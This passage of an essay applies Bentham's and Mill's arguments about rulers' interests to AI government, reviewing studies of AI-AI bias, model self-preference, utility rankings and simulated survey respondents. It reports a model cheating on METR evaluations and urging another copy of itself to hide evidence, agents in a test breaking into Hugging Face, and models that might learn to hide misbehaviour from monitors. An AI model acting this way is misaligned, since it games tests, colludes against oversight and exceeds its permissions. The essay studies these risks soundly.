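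METR's tests concentrated on what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, and they do not settle whether it cheated from habit or in pursuit of a goal. METR was measuring the model rather than training it, so the model presumably had no further reward to gain by cheating. That suggests habit, as it would in a judge who kept holding ten hearings after moving from fees to a salary. But the model used different tricks in different tasks, which suggests something more flexible than a fixed routine. OpenAI also reported attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This looks more like pursuing a goal, though a general habit of finding shortcuts and hiding mistakes might produce the same behaviour.

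Interest-begotten prejudice weakens the contrast with human judges. A judge who learned the profession's rules as the proper way to do justice could hold ten hearings without thinking about his fees. His conduct would still reflect the interests of the judges who designed the procedure, much as a model's conduct reflects the scores its developers used in training.

Thorstad is more hopeful about language models than about simpler agents, because they understand much of what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

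METR's results are a reason not to rely on such answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much later model, could presumably explain why stealing the answers to a test is wrong, but it cheated anyway. Cheating on a coding test is very far from harming everyone on earth, so METR's findings do little to refute Thorstad's main claim, which is about catastrophe. But a ruler can have a sinister interest without causing a catastrophe. Bentham's judges did their damage through ordinary delays and expenses, and did not need to disempower anybody.

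Catching this behaviour may also become harder. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. The rate of detected cheating is itself a score, and a model can lower it by cheating less or by hiding it better. METR praised OpenAI for not training the model on its written reasoning, because such training could lead a model to conceal its intentions.

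METR could keep its own records and decide how to count the cheating, but an AI ruler might control the statistics office and the inspectors, much as Bentham's judges set their own fees. If it pursued a high score, it would then also have a reason to protect its position, because new rulers could change the measure or have someone else do the counting.

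## Would AI systems favour one another over people?

Mill feared government by any single class because its members could each be honest and still agree on measures that hurt everyone else. A government that relied on AI would probably use many systems, some of which would judge bids or benefit claims that others had helped to write. If the systems favoured one another, people could lose out even if no system was trying to keep its position or raise its score.

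AI systems would count as a class in Mill's sense only if they shared a tendency to favour bad measures and that tendency came from an apparent interest. Experiments on language models have mostly tested for the shared tendency.

### A taste for AI prose

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models prefer items described by a model. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote their own descriptions of the same items. Each model then recommended a product, paper or film based on the two descriptions, without being told who had written which.

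The AI descriptions might simply have been better. To check, Laurito and colleagues gave 13 research assistants the same choices for the texts that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written.

| Item and writer of the AI text | People chose the AI version | Models chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
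| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

Only six people judged each kind of item, so the human figures are rough. The gap is small or absent for films. Better writing could explain much of the result for papers, but it doesn't explain the result for products well, because people usually preferred the human version.

Some models also tended to pick whichever text came first. Llama 3.1 70B did so for 73% of products. Because Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, this habit could not create a preference for AI texts but would make an existing one look weaker. In their example, a model that picks the first text 80% of the time, and the AI text in nine out of ten of the remaining cases, would appear to choose AI texts only 58% of the time.

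Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed the same 21,828 choices to test whether the models were favouring their own writing. He measured whether a model chose its own text more often than expected, given how attractive each writer's text was to every model and how much each model liked AI text in general. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The data would probably have revealed a difference of about 3.4 points or more. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time.

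Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a business interest in the answer, but anyone can check his figures against the public data. If he is right, the models share a preference that puts human writers at a disadvantage with all of them. This is worse for people than if each model favoured its own prose, because the models would then be rivals, with the divided interests that Mill relied on, and a human writer might do well when they disagreed.

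Models' preference for AI prose may be largely about style. In his review of later work, Żatuchin reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) reduced models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half by rewriting both answers in one style. He also cites a 2026 study in which Yang and colleagues gave 20 models pairs of equally good answers. Eight models favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other. Both studies tested how models judge answers rather than how they choose products. The five models in Laurito and colleagues' experiment date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may have a weaker preference for AI prose or a different one.

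### Loyalty to an assigned name

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) looked for favouritism that had nothing to do with style. They made about 41,000 queries in 72 experiments on eight models. Most used a word-association task adapted from psychology. Given two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, the model had to write one of the names after each word. A model with no preference would match its own name to pleasant words, and its rival's to unpleasant ones, about half the time.

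On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 did so between 87% and 98% of the time. But when Lehr and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o through the interface that programmers use, the preference disappeared. This seems to be because the website gives the model a hidden instruction that begins by telling it that it is ChatGPT, while the other interface does not. Without that instruction, GPT-4o did not reliably identify itself, and when asked which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0.

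This accident let the researchers change a model's identity with one sentence. When they told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it favoured GPT over Gemini 94% of the time. When they told it that it was Gemini, the figure fell to 0.2%. Models told that they were "Kingo", a model that does not exist, came to favour Kingo. GPT-4o also favoured OpenAI over Google when told it was ChatGPT, and Google over OpenAI when told it was Gemini.

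Lehr and colleagues considered two simpler explanations. Seeing the name "ChatGPT" might be enough to call up pleasant words, but the sentence "You are not ChatGPT" did not have the same effect. The models might also have been playing a part, so the researchers told them to be neutral and unbiased, but this made little difference. The second check is weaker, because a model playing ChatGPT might, like most people, fail to be neutral when told to.

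The favouritism carried over into practical decisions, though it was much milder. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate job candidates who had praised a particular model, security software built on one, and a hospital chatbot powered by one. Under its own name, GPT-4o gave the GPT-powered chatbot a safety score of 4.77 out of 7 and the Gemini-powered one 4.61. Under the name Gemini, it gave the GPT version 4.57 and the Gemini version 5.12. Across all these tests, ratings favoured the option linked to the assigned name 65.6% of the time.

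None of this pits AI systems against people. Both job candidates were human, and the one who gained had praised the right model. An official who wanted a government's AI to favour one supplier might only need to give the AI that supplier's name. Systems with different names would favour different companies, so they would not easily form a single class.

### Whom models believe

Favouring an AI over a person could also mean believing it more readily. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted a famous experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people often denied what they could plainly see because everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer. The new version worked as follows:

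1. A model answered a multiple-choice question alone. The researchers kept only the questions it got right.
2. They gave it the question again, together with answers from seven supposed participants, who all chose the same wrong option.
3. They counted how often the model switched to that option, and whether this depended on who the participants were said to be.

The test covered twelve models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on nine kinds of task. When the seven participants had no label, the models switched 13.3% of the time.

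| How the researchers divided the participants | Wrong answer came from the model's own group | Wrong answer came from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |

The models followed a wrong AI majority more often than an unlabelled one. They followed a human majority slightly less often than an unlabelled one, but that difference could be chance. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to defer to people may keep them from discounting human opinions as they do those of other outsiders. Or the models may have treated unlabelled participants as human, so that labelling them as human made little difference.

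Given the other rows, it is hard to interpret this as solidarity among machines. Models in Group Blue distrusted Group Green far more than AI assistants distrusted humans, although the colours meant nothing. If these averages hold for Llama, a Llama model also followed fellow AIs that were GPT models less readily than it followed people labelled human. These look like the ordinary effects of dividing participants into "us" and "them", and AI versus human is one of several possible divisions.

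More worryingly, when six AI assistants gave the wrong answer, the models sided with them more often if a single human gave the right answer than if no human objected. By contrast, one ally was usually enough to make Asch's human subjects trust what they saw.

Letting the models reason before they answered cut the switching from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed nearly all the effects of group labels, including those for AI and humans. Many systems now reason this way, but a government might turn the reasoning off to save money when deciding millions of benefit claims.

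Soffer and colleagues think models picked up this favouritism from human writing, which is full of people who trust insiders and doubt strangers. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) provide independent support for this in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*. They had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, wrote positively about their own group and negatively about others. People may have evolved this bias because they needed their group to survive, a need the models don't have.

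### Putting a price on wellbeing

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the most direct comparison between AI systems and people. They tested whether a model's choices add up to a consistent set of values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as a fall in global poverty or the gift of a kayak, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They used many such choices to estimate a utility for each event, a number that is higher the more often the model prefers that event to others.

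To compare different people or AI systems, they varied the amount of wellbeing each received and fitted a curve to the model's choices:

utility of *N* units = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

Here *a* measures how much the model responds to larger amounts, and *b* measures how much it favours the recipient regardless of the amount. The exchange rate between two recipients is the ratio of amounts at which the model assigns them equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. It also appeared to value one life in Japan about as highly as ten in the United States.

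These ratios can sound more alarming than the choices behind them. When *a* is low, the model's choices depend little on numbers, so a slight preference for one recipient can look like a willingness to sacrifice a hundred others. Suppose two recipients have the same *a*, and their values of *b* differ by 2.3. If *a* is 1, the exchange rate is about 10 to 1, because e to the power 2.3 is about 10. If *a* is 0.5, the same difference gives a rate of about 100 to 1.

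A model with no view still has to pick A or B, so the method might create preferences. Mazeika and colleagues partly address this. They showed each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would come out as indifferent. Random answers would also produce many cycles, in which a model prefers one event to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled groups of three events formed such a cycle. When these models answered open-ended questions, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

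So the choices are probably not random, but a model can rank options consistently without the ranking reflecting its values. It might lean towards whichever option contains words it associates with hardship or with itself, without weighing one life against another. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o may deny valuing some countries' lives above others' when asked outright. They treat the ranking as what the model really values, but neither the ranking nor the denial shows how GPT-4o would allocate a hospital budget.

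In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind surveys used to identify which culture's values a model shares: that the values belong to the model and are not a product of the test's design, that the model's answers on a few issues predict its answers on others, and that a prompt can reliably make it adopt a particular culture's outlook. They concluded that such surveys have significant limitations and need systematic checks. An exchange rate also depends on the first two assumptions. GPT-4o's apparent selfishness may be a product of the test unless the model also favours itself when the question has a different form and when something other than wellbeing is at stake.

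Other results in *Utility Engineering* count against the view that AI systems are a selfish class. Larger models were generally more averse to gaining power by force, with some exceptions. Unlike the employers in Parliament in Mill's day, a model can also be retrained. The researchers retrained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73% to 91%.

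### Do AI systems form a class?

The nearest thing to a common bad measure comes from experiments on how models rate AI as a field. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for advice on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the models' lists of five suggestions, usually in first place. This could be good advice, so the researchers also had the models estimate salaries from American job records. They took pairs of closely matched jobs and changed only the title. A title that mentioned AI raised the estimate by 10.2%, although the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more.

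All 11 models overestimated pay by more for AI jobs than for matched jobs outside AI. A government that let any of them set its education budget might train too many people for AI work and too few for nursing. But the gains would go to AI companies and their staff, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the models counted these as gains for themselves.

On a strict reading, a shared leaning without a motive therefore fails Mill's test. The motive matters because a class with something to gain, like Bentham's fee-earning judges, will look for another way to get it when people block the first. A model that merely prefers AI prose has no reason to look for another way to favour AI if engineers disguise the style. Mill also takes a looser view of interest, as a person's settled habits of feeling and thought, but most of these leanings are not settled enough to meet even that, because they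 change with a name in the prompt or shrink when the model reasons. The preference for AI prose comes closest, because all five models shared it without any prompting about their identity.

The motive may lie with people rather than AI systems. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", in which anyone who wants a fair hearing from an AI must pay for another AI to write for them. Companies that sell writing assistants would profit from the tax, so they would have a sinister interest in leaving the bias alone, much as the lawyers Bentham criticised profited from a procedure too complicated for their clients.

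AI agents have come closer to acting as a class outside these experiments. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Soffer and colleagues note that the agents called themselves "the swarm" and put strong pressure on one another to conform. Those that joined had something like a shared apparent interest in the attack. But this interest came from the test they were taking, not from being AI systems, and about 500 agents did not join.

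Copies of one model would be more alike than the members of any human class. Mill's plan for balancing labourers and employers in Parliament relied on a few fair-minded members on each side. A thousand copies of one model contain no such minority unless their instructions or experience differ, because they will usually miss the same points in a case.

Copies of a model have the same temperament, but they may have no shared interest like the one that employers of differing temperaments have in lower wages. One copy can prosecute a case while another defends it, and if a meaningless label such as Blue or Green can make a model distrust outsiders, a government could probably set copies to check one another. However, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence, which is a reason to test such checks before relying on them. Even honest checking would catch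 only the mistakes that the second copy could recognise.

Buying models from several companies would help less than one might hope. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities grew more alike as the models became more capable, perhaps because developers train them on much the same text. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found a similar pattern in more recent models on at least one question, how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe such as human extinction. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while human experts disagreed far more. The spread was narrower among models released since March 2026 than among older ones.

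When the researchers asked what would cause the catastrophe, 88% of the models' answers named loss of control over AI. If the models were acting as a class to protect their own interest, they would have had good reason to name a different cause.

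## Could an AI with no interest of its own still overlook people?

Suppose that engineers built an AI ruler that did not protect its position, chase a score or favour other AI systems, and that power did not change it. Bentham's case against it would largely fail, because it would have no sinister interest to restrain. Mill's case might still hold. He thought rulers neglect people excluded from power partly because they are busy and partly because they see other people's lives from outside, and neither cause requires a bad motive.

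### A ruler with time for everyone

Unlike Mill's busy ministers, an AI could read every petition on the day it arrived, so no group would lose out merely because the ruler ran out of time. This answers much of Mill's complaint about attention.

But granting a petition still costs money, however quickly the ruler reads it. Suppose the AI's instructions are to cut the total time people spend travelling to clinics, and it can afford one new clinic. Building it in a city would save a million people one minute each, while building it in a remote valley would save 2,000 people three hours each. That is 1,000,000 minutes in the city and 360,000 in the valley, so the AI builds in the city.

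The AI has read every letter from the valley, but its measure counts a three-hour journey for one person as no worse than an extra minute for each of 180 people, although a patient can die in three hours. Whoever chose the measure probably never had to make that journey.

A human minister might also choose the city, which has more votes. But the valley's voters could campaign against him, and in a close election a rival party might promise them a clinic. Under an AI ruler, the valley's people would have to persuade whoever wrote its instructions, who might have no more reason to listen than Mill's ministers had.

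Petitions also leave out anyone who doesn't write one. Brazil's paper ballots were too difficult for many voters who could barely read, and a government that relied on written complaints would miss the same people. Others stay silent because they expect nothing to change. Mill thought it a great discouragement to a class to have to "plead from outside the door", so a ruler who counted petitions might receive the fewest from the people with the most to complain about. An AI could ask them directly, but somebody would first have to make that a priority.

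### Can a model answer as someone else would?

Mill thought that members of Parliament never looked at a strike as a worker would, and researchers have a rough test of whether an AI can do better. They describe a real person to a language model, have the model answer survey questions as that person, and compare its answers with the person's own. *Out of One, Many* (2022) tested GPT-3 this way, using thousands of backstories from American surveys to create one "silicon subject" for each real respondent. The paper reported evidence that the model reproduced how ideas, attitudes and circumstances go together in real people.

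Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) were less hopeful in *Large language models that replace human participants*. In studies of four models, with 3,200 human participants and 16 demographic identities, they found that models both misportray and flatten groups. A model misportrays blind people, for example, when it gives answers that blind people would not give. One likely cause is that sighted people wrote much of the text from which models learn about blindness. Flattening a group means answering in much the same way for every member. Training encourages this by rewarding likely text, since the likeliest answer for each member is often the most common one in the group.

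A model that misportrayed strikers would repeat Parliament's mistake, and one that treated them as all alike would overlook the workers who opposed a strike or supported it for an unusual reason. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also warn that asking a model to imitate an identity can treat that identity as if it determined what a person thinks.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran a larger test in 2026. It used the model Claude Opus 4.6 to create a "digital twin" of each person in samples of 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 people from three of its surveys, then gave the twins the same questions (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the results were wrong by an average of 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions. The average error was 12.5 points for White adults, 15.1 for Black adults and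 16.1 for Republicans.

Republicans held the presidency at the time, so a model can misread even people with substantial political power. An AI ruler might therefore overlook groups that no elected government would risk ignoring.

The twins also agreed with one another far more than real people did. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of them thought China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of real Americans. All of the twins thought China had been getting stronger, compared with 62% of real Americans.

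The twins also missed changes in opinion. Real approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, while the twins' approval stayed at 46%, according to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026). Most of the error came from Republicans. In April, 88% of the Republican twins approved of Trump, compared with 69% of real Republicans. A ruler who relied on this poll would have thought the public was steady and fairly content, even though nobody had tried to flatter him.

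Different models make different mistakes. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the questions on which GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 came within five points of the real answers, and the two lists only partly overlap. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) found that simulations do best on common patterns of response and worst on answers that are subjective, varied or rare. This suggests that simulations may be less accurate about people whose lives are unlike most other people's.

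### What two hours of conversation adds

The best results for the models come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The paper's latest version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered surveys and played economic games for real money. They repeated these tasks two weeks later, which showed how consistent each person's responses were.

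The researchers gave the model different kinds of information about each person. They then had it predict that person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
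| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic details hardly improved the model's predictions over assuming that everyone thinks alike. With the interview and other survey answers, its accuracy came within seven points of how consistent people were with themselves. It also became fairer to people with different politics, as the accuracy gap between the best-predicted and worst-predicted ideological groups fell from 7.9 points to 5.2, the same as the gap in those groups' self-consistency.

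The simulated people's attitudes still followed their ideology more closely than real people's did. The average correlation between the two was 0.26 among real people and 0.57 in the demographic simulation, and extra information lowered it only to 0.38. Extra information did not improve the simulation of the economic games. The simulated players' choices were closer than real people's to whatever would earn them the most, so a ruler who planned for them would be planning for a public rather like the one in James Mill's essay.

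Park and colleagues' results do not contradict Pew's. Pew measured errors in the percentages for whole groups, partly on questions about recent events. Park and colleagues mostly measured how well a model predicted individuals' answers to long-standing questions, and they warn that a simulation can predict individuals well and still misrepresent a population. Better methods may narrow the remaining gap between models' answers and people's. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) cites earlier work in which training models on survey data reduced the difference by up to 46%.

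The accurate simulations depended on asking people about themselves. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60, and at that price a government could interview ten million adults for $600 million. The interviews might not need to last two hours, because accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers removed four-fifths of each one. But a ruler who did this would no longer be judging people's lives purely from outside, since they would have supplied their own perspective.

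### Best judges and necessary interlocutors

Many defences of democracy rely on the best-judge principle, that each person is the best judge of their own interests. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* gives several reasons to doubt it. People who can't bring themselves to do what is good for them may decide that they never wanted it. People are also too optimistic about their own prospects and care too much about the present. An AI with access to a man's bank records could plausibly judge better than he does whether he is saving enough for old age.

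The article therefore defends a weaker idea, the necessary interlocutor principle. Others may understand my interests better than I do, but they must still include me in their deliberations about those interests and test their conclusions against what I tell them.

One reason such an AI could still overlook people is that they know things about their own circumstances that others do not. Someone who has to claim benefits from corrupt officials learns how the office really works, while someone who has never needed benefits may not suspect the corruption. This knowledge also goes out of date as injustice takes new forms, and the people who suffer from them can alert everyone else.

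People also know their own fears and attitudes, which affect what will help them. The article describes a patient who avoids treatment because he dreads injections, or who ignores a doctor's advice because he feels overlooked. A good simulation might predict the fear and suggest tablets instead. It might also predict that he will ignore advice because nobody has consulted him, but someone would still have to consult him to solve that problem.

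Sometimes people may not yet have a preference for an AI to predict. The article cites the philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that reasons often leave a choice open until a person comes to care about one option more than another. A village might have equally good reasons to want a library or a football pitch. If the villagers have not decided, an AI cannot discover which they prefer, but it could choose for them and call its choice a prediction.

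Mill called each person the "only safe guardian" of his own interests. This differs from the best-judge principle, though the two are easily confused. A lawyer may understand a client's interests better than the client does and still neglect them, so the client may be the safer guardian. Mill also said that the workers' view of labour questions, right or wrong, ought to be "respectfully listened to", which is close to the necessary interlocutor principle.

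Pew Research Center takes a similar position on polling. It accepts that AI may get better at imitating people's answers, but says a core point of polling is to ask real people for their views. As a polling organisation, Pew has an obvious interest in saying so, but the example of the patient who feels overlooked gives its position some independent support.

An AI without interests might listen better than human rulers in one respect. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* argues that privileged people often avoid learning about injustices that benefit them because they want to keep thinking of themselves as good. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang found something similar in a 2007 experiment. One player chose how to divide money with another and could press a button, for free, to learn whether the option that paid her more would hurt the other player. Most of those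 who chose selfishly did not press it.

An AI with no privileges or self-image to protect would have no such reason to avoid the truth. It might take the strikers' case more seriously than a Parliament of employers did. But it would have learned about strikes partly from the writings of employers and their friends, so it could inherit gaps in their knowledge without sharing their motive.

The necessary interlocutor principle requires a ruler to hear people, but not to give them a vote. A ruler could discuss a decision with everyone affected, then do as it liked, and still satisfy the principle.

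### Counting the votes people would have cast

The philosopher Jason Brennan has proposed a system that keeps elections but corrects them for ignorance. He calls it "government by simulated oracle", and Malcolm explains how it would work:

1. Citizens rank the candidates, take a test of basic political knowledge and give anonymous details about themselves, such as income and ethnicity.
2. Analysts use these data to estimate how citizens would have ranked the candidates if they had all been well informed.
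3. The estimate replaces the actual result.

Suppose 80% of poor voters do badly on the test, and 60% of those prefer Party A to Party B. Of the 20% who do well, only 30% prefer Party A. In an ordinary election, 54% of poor voters would choose Party A. A simple version of Brennan's system would count the poor as if only 30% of them had chosen it, because that is the share of the well-informed poor who did.

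Such corrections could change results. According to Malcolm, the political scientist Scott Althaus estimated in 1998 that correcting for differences in knowledge shifted opinion by an average of seven percentage points on certain questions. On one policy question in five, the public as a whole might have preferred a different answer.

Malcolm thinks this system keeps the main benefit of universal suffrage. If Party A would make poor people worse off, well-informed poor people will vote against it, and the system will count less-informed poor people as voting the same way. Party A must then improve its policies for the poor or risk losing. It cannot win by pleasing only educated voters, because the estimate accounts for income and background as well as knowledge.

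The best-judge principle does not rule this out altogether. Malcolm imagines a poor voter who wants a higher minimum wage and wrongly believes that Party A will provide it. Switching her vote to Party B respects her judgement of what she wants and corrects only her mistake about how to get it. He also imagines a group that opposes spending on international development but would support it if better informed. In that case the system overrides the group's judgement of what to want, which the best-judge principle would forbid if the spending affected the group's own interests.

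The necessary interlocutor principle causes more trouble for Brennan's system, which collects information from voters but never shows them the corrected ballot and asks what is wrong with it. Suppose people in a poor district vote against the government because they believe a factory is poisoning their wells. The official test marks this belief as false, and well-informed poor people elsewhere have no reason to share it. The system treats the protest as ignorance and removes it from the count. If the wells are poisoned, the only voters who knew have lost their power to punish the government for it.

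The estimate is also likely to be least reliable for the people who most need it. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* reports that Black and Hispanic Americans score lower than white Americans on tests of political knowledge, and women lower than men, partly because of unequal access to schools and workplaces that teach it. So a disadvantaged group may have few high scorers from whom to estimate what the rest would think. Those few may also differ from the rest of the group in ways the demographic details don't record, such as having secure jobs.

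Malcolm recognises a different weakness, that the government could design the test to favour itself. Brennan expects a political battle over the test and suggests that randomly chosen citizens might define competence. That would make the test fairer, but the citizens who wrote it could still be unaware of the wells.

So Malcolm is right that parties would still have a reason to court every group, provided the estimate is accurate and independent. But they would be responding to the estimate rather than to the group itself, so a group would be protected only as far as the analysts had understood it.

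Isaac Asimov took the idea further in his 1955 story *Franchise*. A computer called Multivac absorbs everything humanity has produced, briefly interviews a single "voter of the year" and decides who will run the country. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) discuss the story in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* and object that there is no collective will for such a machine to discover, because what a people wants depends partly on the procedure used to find out.

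For example, suppose an AI knows everyone's preferences perfectly. A road is the first choice of 40% of a town, a clinic of 35% and a school of 25%, and everyone who wants the school would rather have the clinic than the road. The road wins if the AI counts only first choices, but the clinic beats the road by 60% to 40% in a run-off. Perfect knowledge of individuals does not settle which method to use. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that a people can use an AI's estimates of its preferences as a guide but should not treat them as binding decisions.

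### Mill's superhuman despot

In the third chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill responded to the common claim that despotism would be the best form of government if one could be sure of a good despot. He argued that the despot would have to be "all-seeing" as well as good. The despot would need accurate, detailed reports on every branch of government in every district, and enough hours in the day to supervise them all. Mill thought hardly any good man would agree to take on such a task.

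Mill then set the difficulty aside and imagined a man of "superhuman mental activity" who could do it. He objected that this man's subjects would become "a mentally passive people", not that the man would still neglect them.

According to Mill, few people will think hard about public affairs if their conclusions can have no effect. Even under a mild despot, people could at most make suggestions, and only those with an established reputation could expect a hearing. People's sympathies would also shrink, because they come to care about their country by doing things for it. Mill thought that jury service and parish offices taught ordinary Englishmen to weigh interests other than their own. Without such duties, most people would turn their attention to material comforts and then to amusement.

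Mill also considered a despot who allowed a free press and local self-government. Such a ruler would eventually face a public that disagreed with him. If he gave way, he would become a constitutional monarch whom nobody could remove. If he refused, he would have to suppress the opposition or live in permanent conflict with it. Even while he was tolerant, his subjects would know he could take their freedom back.

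Mill's evidence for this decline is poor. He relied on broad contrasts between free and despotic states, and on prejudices about whole peoples, such as his claim that "Orientals" are the most envious of mankind. Many citizens of democracies take little part in politics but stay mentally active, because they have work, families and clubs to think about. His claim about juries is more believable, since it describes a particular activity and what people might learn from it.

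The argument from passivity does not depend on the argument from neglect. The superhuman despot's subjects might have excellent clinics and fair wages and still lose the habit of thinking about public affairs. The British workers of Mill's day, by contrast, were hardly passive. They organised strikes and argued their case, but he thought Parliament ignored their view.

The remedies also differ. Better simulations could help an AI ruler notice what people need, but they would give people nothing to do and might even remove occasions when officials now have to consult them. Jury service would give people practice in public affairs, but an AI that filled every jury with citizens could still misunderstand strikes. Anyone defending AI rule against Mill therefore has to answer both arguments.

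Neglect could also return if people became passive. Park and colleagues' simulations worked best when people had talked for two hours about their lives and opinions. If Mill was right about despotism, an AI ruler's subjects would gradually stop forming opinions about how it governed them, so it would learn less each time it asked.

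## Would the power to remove a ruler work on an AI?

In the *Constitutional Code*, Bentham planned a state in which the people could watch and dismiss those who governed them, rather than rely on rulers to ask what they thought. He called such arrangements securities and designed them for human officials, who want to keep their posts and fear disgrace. These securities may not work on an AI that lacks these feelings.

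### Bentham's securities

Schofield quotes a passage from August 1822 in which Bentham reduced his strategy to three principles. Governments ought to aim at the greatest happiness of the greatest number. Rulers actually aim at their own happiness. A constitution therefore has to join the two interests, so that officials can do well for themselves only by doing their duty.

Bentham had liked the idea of joining interest to duty since 1778, when he praised a bill that tied a prison governor's pay to the amount of work his prisoners did. But such a governor would also gain by working his prisoners to exhaustion. This kind of incentive is only as safe as the measure it rewards, as engineers who train AI systems on scores have found.

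In the *Code*, the people are sovereign. They elect a legislature every year by secret ballot, and they can remove a member who betrays them or have him punished. The legislature has similar control over the ministers, who control the officials below them. Bentham thought one person fully controls another only if he can both dismiss and punish him. The threat of dismissal works only if the official wants to keep his post, and the threat of punishment works only if he can suffer.

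Neither is much use unless people know what officials are doing, so Bentham wanted as much publicity as possible. Each department would keep public records of its money and supplies. Ministers would receive visitors in a many-sided room lined with waiting boxes, from which people could see and hear how the minister treated other visitors. Someone reporting a crime could use a private box. Each office would have a single holder, because members of a board can shift blame to one another. Publicity helps only if people who watch an official can tell when he is doing wrong.

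Bentham called the watching public the Public Opinion Tribunal. Anyone who takes notice of a public question belongs to it, including foreigners and people who can't vote. He compared a newspaper to its courtroom, where the editor receives an accusation against an official, prints the official's reply and other people's evidence, and publishes a verdict. The tribunal cannot imprison or dismiss anyone, but its members can withhold their respect and the favours that go with it. This works only if the official needs other people's help or good opinion.

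Bentham also counted low pay as a safeguard. He grouped it with small budgets and the absence of titles as ways to leave an official with less power to corrupt others. The assumption is that an official with spare money might use it to buy support.

An AI ruler would fit some of these assumptions better than others. It might be easier to watch than any minister, because it could record every decision. It would draw no salary, though Bentham's reason for low pay would also support limits on the money and computers it controlled. But the Public Opinion Tribunal would have little influence over a ruler that needed nobody's company or respect. Such a ruler would have reason to care about public opinion mainly if the public could remove it.

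### When the threat of removal works

We can write the logic of removal as a simple condition. Let *G* be what a ruler gains by misrule, *V* the value it places on office, and *p* the amount by which misrule raises its chance of losing office. The threat restrains the ruler when

*p* × *V* > *G*

| Added chance of removal (*p*) | Value of office (*V*) | Expected loss (*p* × *V*) | Gain from misrule (*G*) | Does the threat work? |
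|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 15 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 15 | No |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 15 | No |

The threat of removal deters misrule only to the extent that governing badly makes removal more likely. A ruler who expects to lose the next election however well he governs has nothing more to fear from governing badly. Publicity helps because it makes voters more likely to notice misrule and to blame the right person.

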